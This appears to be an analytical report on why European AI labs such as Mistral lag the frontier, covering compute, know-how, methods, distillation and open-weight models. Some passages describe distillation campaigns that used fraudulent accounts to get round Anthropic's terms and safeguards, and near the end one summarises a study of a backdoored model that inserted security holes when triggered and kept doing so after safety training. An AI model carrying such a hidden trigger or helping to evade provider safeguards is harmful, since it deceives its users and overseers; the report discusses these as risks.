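Mistral is the best European evidence that people can take know-how with them to a new company. Its co-founders Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on the first Llama model at Meta. Mistral released its first model in September 2023, five months after its founding. The model had 7 billion parameters and beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and their company now has the highest-scoring model. A company can also develop know-how without hiring many veterans, as DeepSeek did when it got close to the frontier mainly with young researchers trained in China.

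Some doubt that hiring is enough, because engineers who move leave behind most of what they used. They can't legally take the code, the data, the reinforcement learning environments or the records of thousands of experiments. No one person knows the whole process either, because data, chip software, pre-training and reinforcement learning are separate specialities. New colleagues also need time to learn whose judgement to trust. H, a Paris start-up, announced $220 million of funding in May 2024. Within about three months, three of its five founders had left over disagreements with the other two, and all three who left had come from DeepMind.

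Meta's record gives this reply some support. The company hired dozens of researchers from rivals in 2025 and already had its own code, data and chips, but it still trails the three leaders. SpaceXAI reached the top and then fell back. Both companies had other problems, and two cases are too few to isolate the effect of broken-up teams. They suggest that a company with enough money can get near the frontier within two or three years, but that staying there is harder.

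They also count against the strong version of the Pleias claim. Compute alone may not produce know-how, but compute and experienced staff together evidently can. Continuous practice isn't enough either. Mistral has trained models continuously for more than three years and is still far behind. It lacks practice at the largest scale, which it can't get without more chips.

### How quickly does the skill fade?

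Nobody seems to have measured whether know-how decays when a team stops building models. Stasenko and Langlais assert that it does, but they don't compare teams that stopped with teams that carried on. "Decay" could mean that a team's methods become outdated or that its members leave.

Methods become outdated quickly. If they improve fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a team that stopped for a year would fall behind by less than a factor of four, because it could still read papers and study open-weight models. Losing people is probably the greater danger, because researchers who want to train large models will leave for labs where they can.

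The German company Aleph Alpha is the closest European test of whether developers lose skills when they stop building large models. In 2023 it said that its largest model matched GPT-3, and in 2024 it stopped competing to build the biggest models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model wasn't enough to sustain a business, so the case is better evidence about the role of money than about lost skills.

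An article in Lawfare proposes that Europe maintain a latent capacity in AI, as Japan does in nuclear weapons. Japan has no such weapons but has the industry and the plutonium to make them quickly. After a major disruption, Europe could then deploy open-weight models fast, or train a "good enough" model of its own from scratch. The proposal seems to conflict only partly with Stasenko and Langlais. Japan's option depends on a civilian nuclear industry that has kept engineers at work for decades, and the design of a basic nuclear weapon hardly changes, whereas frontier AI changes every few months. Teams that keep training smaller models could plausibly preserve the ability to build a useful one in an emergency, but they would still have to learn how to run a frontier-sized project by doing it.

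## Which explanation the evidence favours

The evidence is strongest for a shortage of compute. No company has reached the frontier without a very large amount of it, and Europe's only serious contender has had experienced people from the start but never enough chips. Yet some companies with plenty of compute have also fallen behind, so methods and know-how probably determine which of the labs with enough compute leads. Each cause also strengthens the others, so nobody can divide the gap neatly among them.

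### Companies that had one ingredient and lacked another

SpaceXAI is the best test of how far compute alone can take a company. Its Grok 4, released in July 2025 after an unusually large training run, led Artificial Analysis's index for about a month, until OpenAI released GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. According to a New York Times report summarised in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026), Elon Musk told staff in November 2026 that the company was falling behind in AI.

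The company now earns more by renting its chips to the labs that beat it. Faisal puts Anthropic's payments at about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity it ordered, and Google's at about $800 million, for a total of about $47 billion a year. Compute rental already brings in more than half the revenue of SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026 (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*).

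This is good evidence that compute isn't sufficient, though the company couldn't use all of its chips well. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, says Bloomberg reported that engineers ran into delays and mismatched chips when they tried to link Colossus 1, the first Memphis data centre, to the company's other sites. Using a large cluster well takes know-how, so that problem partly supports the know-how explanation. The rentals also leave fewer chips for Grok, but they began only in May 2026, long after Grok 4 had lost its lead. They don't prove that Musk has given up, either. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, suggests that SpaceX also wanted revenue to show investors before it sold shares.

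Meta is a similar case. Its largest Llama 3 model came close to the best closed models in July 2024, but the Llama 4 models of April 2025 disappointed, and Meta reportedly discussed abandoning the largest of them. Despite a hiring spree in 2025 and a huge stock of chips, Meta hasn't reached the top three since. It has also moved away from the open-weight releases that Mark Zuckerberg championed in 2024. It's hard to say what went wrong, because the team and strategy have changed and the estimate of Meta's compute is uncertain, but a shortage of chips looks unlikely.

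DeepSeek had strong methods and far fewer chips. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1 with perhaps a tenth of the training compute, which is the best single piece of evidence that methods matter. The timing helped, because labs had only just learned how to train reasoning models and the first gains were unusually large. DeepSeek has not overtaken the leaders since. When it released V4 in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind them (Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*). The gap is probably larger, because benchmarks miss some weaknesses.

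Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model, with 46 points on the Intelligence Index to Mistral's 26. Moonshot was founded in 2023, like Mistral, and American export controls limit the chips it can buy. Moonshot hasn't published how much compute it uses, but spending at two other Chinese labs gives an idea of the scale. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. Some of the Chinese labs' efficiency may come from distilling American models, in which case they rely indirectly on American compute.

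Mistral had founders from DeepMind and Meta but little capital. It did well with a small model in 2023, but its flagship now trails the best American model by 39 points, as the compute explanation would predict. The 20-point gap to Moonshot is harder to explain by a lack of chips. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 with about a fifth of the compute that Mistral probably used for Large 4, so Chinese labs don't seem to have needed enormous final training runs to get ahead. Those labs may have had much more research compute than Mistral, and Mistral may have spent more effort on languages and customers' needs that the index hardly measures. But weaker methods or less know-how probably explain part of the gap to Moonshot.

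These cases are few, and none isolates a single factor. Still, the three leaders each had more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and no lab with a small fraction of that has matched them. Compute seems to determine whether a company can compete at the frontier, and methods and know-how seem to determine which of those competitors leads. This suggests that Mistral's first problem is compute, while Meta's is methods and know-how.

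### How the causes multiply

Gaps in physical compute and in efficiency multiply to give the gap in effective compute. Suppose that an American lab has ten times as many chips as a European one and gets three times as much capability-building work out of each:

10 × 3 = 30

The European lab's gaps in chips and methods multiply, so it is behind by a factor of 30, not 13. It would still be behind by a factor of 10 if it learned all of its rival's methods, and by a factor of 3 if it had the same number of chips but learned none of them.

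Because the factors multiply, their shares only make sense on a logarithmic scale. Compute's share in this example is log(10) / log(30), or 68%.

A rough version of this calculation is possible for Mistral. The largest training runs of 2026 are probably at least 60 times the size of the run behind Mistral Large 4, and the leading labs' secrets seem to be worth a factor of two to four. Together these imply a 120- to 240-fold gap in effective compute, with compute accounting for 75–85% of it. Mertens and colleagues estimated a similar share using a completely different method. Both inputs are uncertain, and the factor for secrets leaves out know-how. But even if the American labs were ten times as efficient as Mistral, compute would account for 64% of the gap. Its share would fall below half only if they were more than 60 times as efficient.

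Labs also use compute to find better methods, so some of the efficiency gap comes from an earlier gap in compute. Better methods also lead to more compute, because labs can spend the revenue from good models on more chips. A calculation like the one above measures the gap at one moment and can't show how it arose.

### Methods that help large developers more

Compute and efficiency would interact even if every lab published everything, because some methods save more compute in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, and measured how quickly each improved with more compute.

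The measure was loss, the model's prediction error, after subtracting the part that no amount of training can remove. Suppose that loss falls as C^−a with the old method and as C^−b with the new one, where b is larger than a. C is the compute used, counted in multiples of the amount at which the two methods do equally well. A lab that spends C on the new method reaches a loss of C^−b. To match that with the old method, it would need an amount X such that

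X^−a = C^−b, so X = C^(b/a)

The saving from the new method is therefore

X / C = C^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents a and b were equal, switching from LSTMs to Transformers would save every developer the same factor of compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, so the saving is C^0.39, where C is the developer's compute as a multiple of the compute at the crossing point. A developer at 10,000 times the crossing point would save a factor of about 36, and one with ten times as much compute would save a factor of about 87.

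A lab with ten times its rival's compute would get a loss 14% lower if both used LSTMs, and 19% lower if both used Transformers. Switching to Transformers therefore increases the larger lab's advantage, even though neither lab has a secret method.

In the experiments, Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this to about 77 times less at 2017 compute levels. For 2023, they estimate a 3,360-fold efficiency gain over LSTMs from all the methods they considered. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain comes from two changes whose value depends on scale, the Transformer and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data. The many smaller improvements they tested give a combined gain of less than tenfold.

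The extrapolation extends far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters. Mistral Large 4 uses about 1,700 times as many for each token. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the 2023 total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. Mistral already uses Transformers, so this history can't by itself explain why Mistral is behind today, but it matters if newer methods behave the same way.

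Some algorithmic improvements probably save more compute at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models, one estimating a sevenfold saving at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the saving grows with compute. Reinforcement learning may also help large models more, since it works only on tasks that a model sometimes solves. Forethought considers this likely but finds no conclusive measurement.

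Scale also affects which ideas a lab discovers. A method that cuts compute by a factor of 100 in a huge run may save almost nothing in a small test, or even do harm, so a lab that can run only small tests may discard it. A lab that can run the large test needs less judgement to recognise the method's value, because the benefit is obvious in the results.

Better data, by contrast, may help small models more than large ones, because small models have little capacity to waste on text that careful filtering would remove. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on every combination of seven model recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the oldest dataset to the newest cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while moving from the oldest recipe to the newest cut it by a factor of only 3.7. This is the most encouraging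 result for European labs, because they can download the same datasets.

But 10¹⁹ FLOP is less than a millionth of the compute that training Mistral Large 4 probably took. Patel and Han think newer model recipes mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into memory, and small experiments can't measure that. The experiments also didn't test synthetic data or expert-written material, which the leading labs can buy in much larger amounts. More generally, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some common assumptions could change estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten.

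### Inventing new methods with few chips

A European lab could try to make up for its shortage of compute by inventing better methods than its rivals. Barnett measured how much compute such inventions have needed. For each of the 36 innovations he found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, he added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and noted the total speed of the chips.

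Many of the innovations needed little compute. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could test them without training a whole model, though some of these nine still needed a lot of chips for a short time. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half with no more than eight H100s.

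The requirements are rising, though. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of computation, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett extrapolates to a median of 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s in 2028. Mistral could meet that requirement, since the cluster that trained Large 4 would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half days at 35% utilisation.

These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at full scale, reinforcement learning and whatever the closed labs have invented but not published. If one idea in 50 worked and each test took Mistral's cluster three and a half days, Mistral would need almost half a year to find one good method. OpenAI, with about 180 times as much compute at the end of 2025, could have done the same work in a day. In practice no lab could use its whole fleet that way, but OpenAI can still try more ideas than Mistral.

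Scarce compute does push labs to be inventive. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for its V3 model, although that share is probably inflated because companies like to cite their own work. Epoch AI says that labs with small training runs can take more technical risks because a failed run costs less. But Epoch AI also points out that the Transformer, scaling laws (formulas that predict how models improve with size) and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, two of the labs with the most compute.

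A new method also closes the gap only if rivals don't copy it. If a European lab triples its efficiency and an American lab with a tenfold advantage copies the idea, the tenfold gap between them remains. Mistral's open weights reveal its architecture, though it can keep its data and training methods private. A lab like Mistral could therefore catch up through new methods, but it would need to find them faster than richer rivals and keep them secret long enough to matter. Epoch AI doubts that labs short of compute can do this well enough to overcome a tenfold gap, and Mistral's gap is larger than that.

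### AI that speeds up AI research

The leading labs now use AI systems for a growing part of their own research. If these systems make the labs better at building AI, Europe could fall further behind even if its share of the world's chips stays the same.

The best measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

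Most of the public evidence comes from an internal benchmark index, on which Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. But when METR included other developers' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. That could mean the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

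Outsiders can't check the main conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are some evidence that the company thinks its methods would be useful to rivals. The tasks in the index also have clear right answers, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result may not carry over to messier work.

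Earlier estimates were lower. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) put the speed-up of engineering work at 1.6 times and that of overall progress at only about 1.15. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's own estimate in September was at least 1.5, and adds that the acceleration is clear only when the data include models Anthropic hasn't released. The increase probably reflects both better models and better measurement.

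Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from more training compute, which grows no faster than before, so the improvement in methods has to make up the difference. If compute provides a share s of normal progress, then methods must improve faster by a factor m, where

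s + (1 − s) × m = 2

With s at one third, m is 2.5, and with s at one half, it is 3. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up the search by a factor of m through labour alone takes m² times as much labour, or roughly six to nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner. The figure depends heavily on the model, but her reasoning shows why compute remains a bottleneck even for a lab with very capable AI researchers.

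Whether this widens the gap depends on how much of the speed-up followers get. If a follower stays six months behind the leader while both move twice as fast, those six months cover as much progress as a year used to. If the follower speeds up less than the leader, the lag grows beyond six months. The table gives the extra lead after one year, in months of progress at the old pace.

| Leader's speed-up | Follower stays at the old pace | Follower speeds up 1.3 times |
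|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 5 months | 1 month |
| 2 times | 12 months | 8 months |
| 3 times | 24 months | 20 months |

European labs will get some of the speed-up, because they can buy access to the leaders' released models. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value (*METR’s latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier*, 2026). People tend to overestimate such gains, but the tools are clearly useful outside Anthropic too. They may also make know-how less scarce, since a good coding agent can already do some work that used to require an experienced engineer.

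The leading labs still have two advantages. They can use their best models months before anybody else, and they have the chips to run far more copies of them. As AI does more of the research, a lab can buy chips to do some of the work that only experienced people could do before. Europe's shortage of compute would then matter more than it does now.

The larger dispute is over whether the acceleration compounds, with each model speeding up work on the next. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but it found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Cotra's point about easy discoveries also applies. The number of human researchers is growing at much the same rate as before, so AI has to keep getting more helpful just to maintain the current pace.

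There is little public evidence so far of a runaway lead. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese and open-weight labs stayed a roughly constant distance behind the frontier up to April 2026. The gap between the best model and Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index then widened from 12 points in October to 19 in November, but only because Anthropic had released a new model and Moonshot had not yet released one in response. A widening trend would show up over several rounds of releases, and the acceleration METR measured is only about a year old.

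## Catching up by copying the leaders

Copying is the cheapest of the five strategies. Chinese labs combine a good deal of copying with a good deal of invention, and their models are about three to ten months behind the best American ones, depending on the test. A European lab with Mistral's money could plausibly get that close, but copying alone is unlikely to take it further. American labs are also making one important kind of copying harder.

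### Does a method help the poorer lab more?

In April 2026 Epoch AI considered how a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute might keep up. The lab could invent better methods, reproduce its rivals' methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Epoch AI judges each route by whether it helps the smaller lab more than the larger one. For example, a new technique that halves the compute needed for a given result would shrink a tenfold gap to fivefold if only the smaller lab used it. If both labs used it, both would get better models, but the gap would still be tenfold.

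Inventing new methods does little to help a poorer lab catch up, because richer labs can run more experiments and can copy whatever it publishes. Reproducing other labs' methods helps only a little more. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement of o1. If that's true, the lab that copied fastest was one of the rich ones. Copies can also be worse than the original. An academic team's imitation of AlphaFold 2 scored 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, against 90% for DeepMind's system.

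Firms gain from one another's research. In one estimate by economists, cited by Epoch AI, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. The estimate is for market value, not compute efficiency, but an effect of that size seems unlikely to make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

Training on a stronger model's outputs passes the test best, since the leader has no stronger rival to learn from.

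### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends many questions or tasks to a strong model, the teacher. It keeps the good answers and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce them token by token. Distillation originally meant training the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the token it picks. Outsiders usually see only the text of a closed model's answers, so they train on that.

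Training on a leading model's answers can involve little data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, producing 10,750 examples in two languages for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

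DeepSeek did something similar on a larger scale, using its own R1 as the teacher. It trained several Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 4 billion tokens. Alibaba had pre-trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens. In the table, AIME is a school mathematics competition, MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

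| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student performs nearly as well as its teacher, R1, which has 671 billion total parameters. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning without R1's answers, and it reached only 47% on AIME. For a small model, then, training on a stronger model's answers worked better than extensive reinforcement learning.

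Even the smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Worked solutions can teach a model how to approach a problem, but 4 billion tokens contain a limited number of facts, and a small model has less room to store them. The two smallest students also had an advantage in mathematics because DeepSeek built them from models that Alibaba had specialised for it.

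For the same reason, it's hard to put one number on the saving. Epoch AI finds that compute spent on distillation replaces several times as much pre-training compute when the goal is a GPQA score, and hundreds of times as much or more when the goal is a MATH score. Broader comparisons show smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, and distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's small models do well against the large models they were distilled from (people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time) but are worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but not tenfold.

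Agents are harder to distil. A student model trained only on the teacher's successful attempts gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, and it will make some in a task with hundreds of steps. A developer copying the leaders therefore still needs reinforcement learning environments and the compute to use them.

Mistral's training runs are perhaps a sixtieth of the size of the largest American ones. If distillation had the same effect as making Mistral's runs three to five times larger, a 12- to 20-fold gap would remain.

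### Terms, defences and models that nobody can copy

Distillation is legal in itself, and OpenAI and Anthropic use it to make small models from their own large ones. But OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of getting round these rules with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek had only 150,000 exchanges, but some used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and those grades can be more useful than the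 answers themselves. Anthropic later attributed another 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account and campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports to China. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

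By October Anthropic had new defences, and it says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that they cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The main target is the reasoning Claude writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic announces progress against distillation"; 许, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own test, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Anthropic now blocks several tricks for extracting the full text and has closed tens of thousands of accounts. It says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away.

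These measures seem to work, at least for now. Z.ai missed its November target for releasing its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

A European lab can buy access to Claude or GPT openly, but the same terms apply, and an American company could enforce them much more easily in Paris than in Beijing. It is safer to distil open-weight models whose licences permit it, as R1's does. These models are behind the frontier, so a model trained on their outputs starts behind it too.

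Keeping a model private is the most effective defence against copying, and even delaying its release helps the leader. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) assumes for the sake of argument that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026. On that assumption, 114 days passed before Anthropic released Fable 5, and a follower that needs four months to match a released model would catch up nearly eight months after training finished.

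### Building on Chinese open-weight models

A European lab can download a model and continue training it instead of imitating its answers. The lab might train it on text in European languages or from a specialised field, then use reinforcement learning on the tasks its customers care about. The Paris start-up H built its Holo models, which operate a computer by looking at the screen, on Alibaba's Qwen. In 2025 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing made a much smaller version of DeepSeek's R1 and said it had removed the Chinese censorship.

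Anyone who downloaded Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in November got a large head start, because the model already scored 20 points higher than Mistral Large 4 on the Intelligence Index.

Such a lab saves some compute on the final training run and more on the rest of research and development. Epoch AI estimates that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which the cluster behind Mistral Large 4 could do in about three weeks at 35% utilisation. But at MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for only an eighth to a quarter of spending on research and development compute. If Moonshot is similar, the total compute behind Kimi K2.5 was four to eight times that of its final run, or three to five months on Mistral's whole cluster.

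A European lab that builds on an open model doesn't gain the ability to make the next one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with its full data recipe. The missing information also makes further training harder, since a model can lose old skills as it learns new ones, and the usual remedy is to mix in some of the original data. A lab that always starts from other people's weights gets practice in the later stages of training but none in pre-training, a loss that worries Stasenko and Langlais of Pleias.

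Nobody can take back weights that a European company has already downloaded, but a Chinese developer can keep its next model closed, as Alibaba already does with its best models. The American government could also interrupt the supply. An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times, Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to become a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power.

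European companies with American customers have another reason for caution. As of October, the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models or put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower restrictions, including procurement bans.

Italy's data-protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over its handling of personal data, but a company that runs the model's weights on its own servers needn't send any data to China. The remaining security risk lies in what the developer trained into the model, deliberately or not. The security firm CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with severe flaws up to 50% more often when a prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

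A hidden instruction could be worse. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model they had trained to insert security holes into code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024 kept doing so after ordinary safety training. A European lab therefore can't count on further training to remove such a fault, though the experiment isn't evidence about any Chinese model, because the researchers planted the fault themselves. The risk is probably acceptable for translating documents or sorting invoices, given some testing, but much harder to accept for an army or an electricity grid.

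Since 1 December there has been a better American alternative, Amazon's Ergo, but it is further behind the best closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the gap at 177 days for Ergo and 93 for Kimi.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers measure such a lag by taking the best open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, uses a separate index for cybersecurity. Mozilla uses METR's data on the length of tasks each model can complete. Raschka uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time. *How far behind are open models?*, from spring 2026, uses 17 separate benchmarks, eight of them with private questions.

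| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

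The difference between public and private tests matters most. Developers of open-weight models probably train on public test questions, or on very similar tasks, more than the closed labs do. But the eight-month gap on private tests may be too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve them badly, and because the makers of closed models may have seen some of the "private" questions. Even so, the gap a customer would notice is probably closer to eight months than to four.

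It is less clear whether the lag is growing. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest in January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues find instead that open models catch up in half the time with each new era of AI. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first version of o1. Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the era of agents.

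Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of catching up. R1 matched o1-preview on several benchmarks after 4.3 months, but on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score the match came four months later, with an updated R1. Three eras are also too few to establish a trend. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 beat it on their tests.

Extrapolating these trends is risky. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June 2026, Dborin extended the trend on one index to project when the lag would reach zero, though he also found that the average lag across 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On the projected date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

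In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the lag has stayed in about that range, since Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months later.

Even a lag of a few months can mean a sizeable gap, because the frontier moves fast. Training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve perhaps fourfold, so the leaders' effective compute grows about 20-fold a year. At that rate, a four-month lag is a gap in effective compute of 20^(4/12), or 2.7 times, and a nine-month lag is a gap of 9.5 times. For labs with so little compute, a lag of this length is compatible with Epoch AI's view that copying narrows a large gap without closing it.

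### What it would take to follow as closely from Europe

All these figures except Raschka's for Ergo describe Chinese labs. *How far behind are open models?* gets nearly the same results for the period since mid-2024 when it includes only Chinese open models. Mistral's lag must be longer, given how far its flagship trails Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Money isn't the main obstacle to joining this group. Mistral's latest funding round was more than ten times what Z.ai spent on research and development compute in the year to June 2025. Costs have risen since then, and Mistral also needs chips to serve its customers. Even so, Europe can afford a follower's budget, though not OpenAI's.

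Mistral would have to release models more often. After a release, a lab's lag grows by a day every day until its next model comes out, so if it is L days behind at each release and T days pass between releases, it is on average

L + T / 2

days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights. With six months between models, that makes an average of about five months. With ten months, roughly the time between Mistral's last two flagships, it would be seven, even if Mistral matched Moonshot on launch day. Moonshot itself would slip to eight if its interval doubled.

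A faster schedule requires a stock of reinforcement learning environments, a team that can prepare one model while another is still in training, and enough research compute for both. If American defences hold, a follower would also have to manage without much of the help that Chinese labs allegedly got from Claude. Some of the leaders' advantages can't be copied from outputs or weights. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may pull ahead by running reinforcement learning directly on feedback from their users, and a follower would need its own users to do the same.

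## Building a European frontier lab

Some people want Europe to build a lab that aims at the frontier, because a lab that copies others stays behind them. Their best argument is that Europe could lose access to American models when it needs them most. The main difficulty is money. The most ambitious plan would cost about $500 billion over four years, while the newest public project, which seven governments launched on 2 December 2026, has a little over €1 billion.

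### The case for trying

The most forceful version is *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026). Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, wrote the essay in June, just after the US government's intervention took Fable 5 off the market. In his account, Washington was worried about cybersecurity at home and didn't seriously consider how the shutdown would affect its allies.

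The premises of his argument are that frontier models will give whoever controls them a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the American government has become too erratic for any ally to rely on. If both are true, a country either owns a frontier model or is at the mercy of those who do. Leicht has long been sceptical of this conclusion, and he still thinks bargaining for access is Europe's best option, but he says the evidence for both premises keeps growing.

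Leicht also thinks a lab close behind the frontier would be no substitute for one at the frontier. If Washington restricts access to the best models, a follower can't distil them or even see what they can do, and if it doesn't, Europe might as well import them. But this argument overlooks short cut-offs such as the June suspension, which lasted 18 days. A European model eight months behind the frontier would have been useful then. His argument works best for a long cut-off from models so powerful that the second-best would offer no protection.

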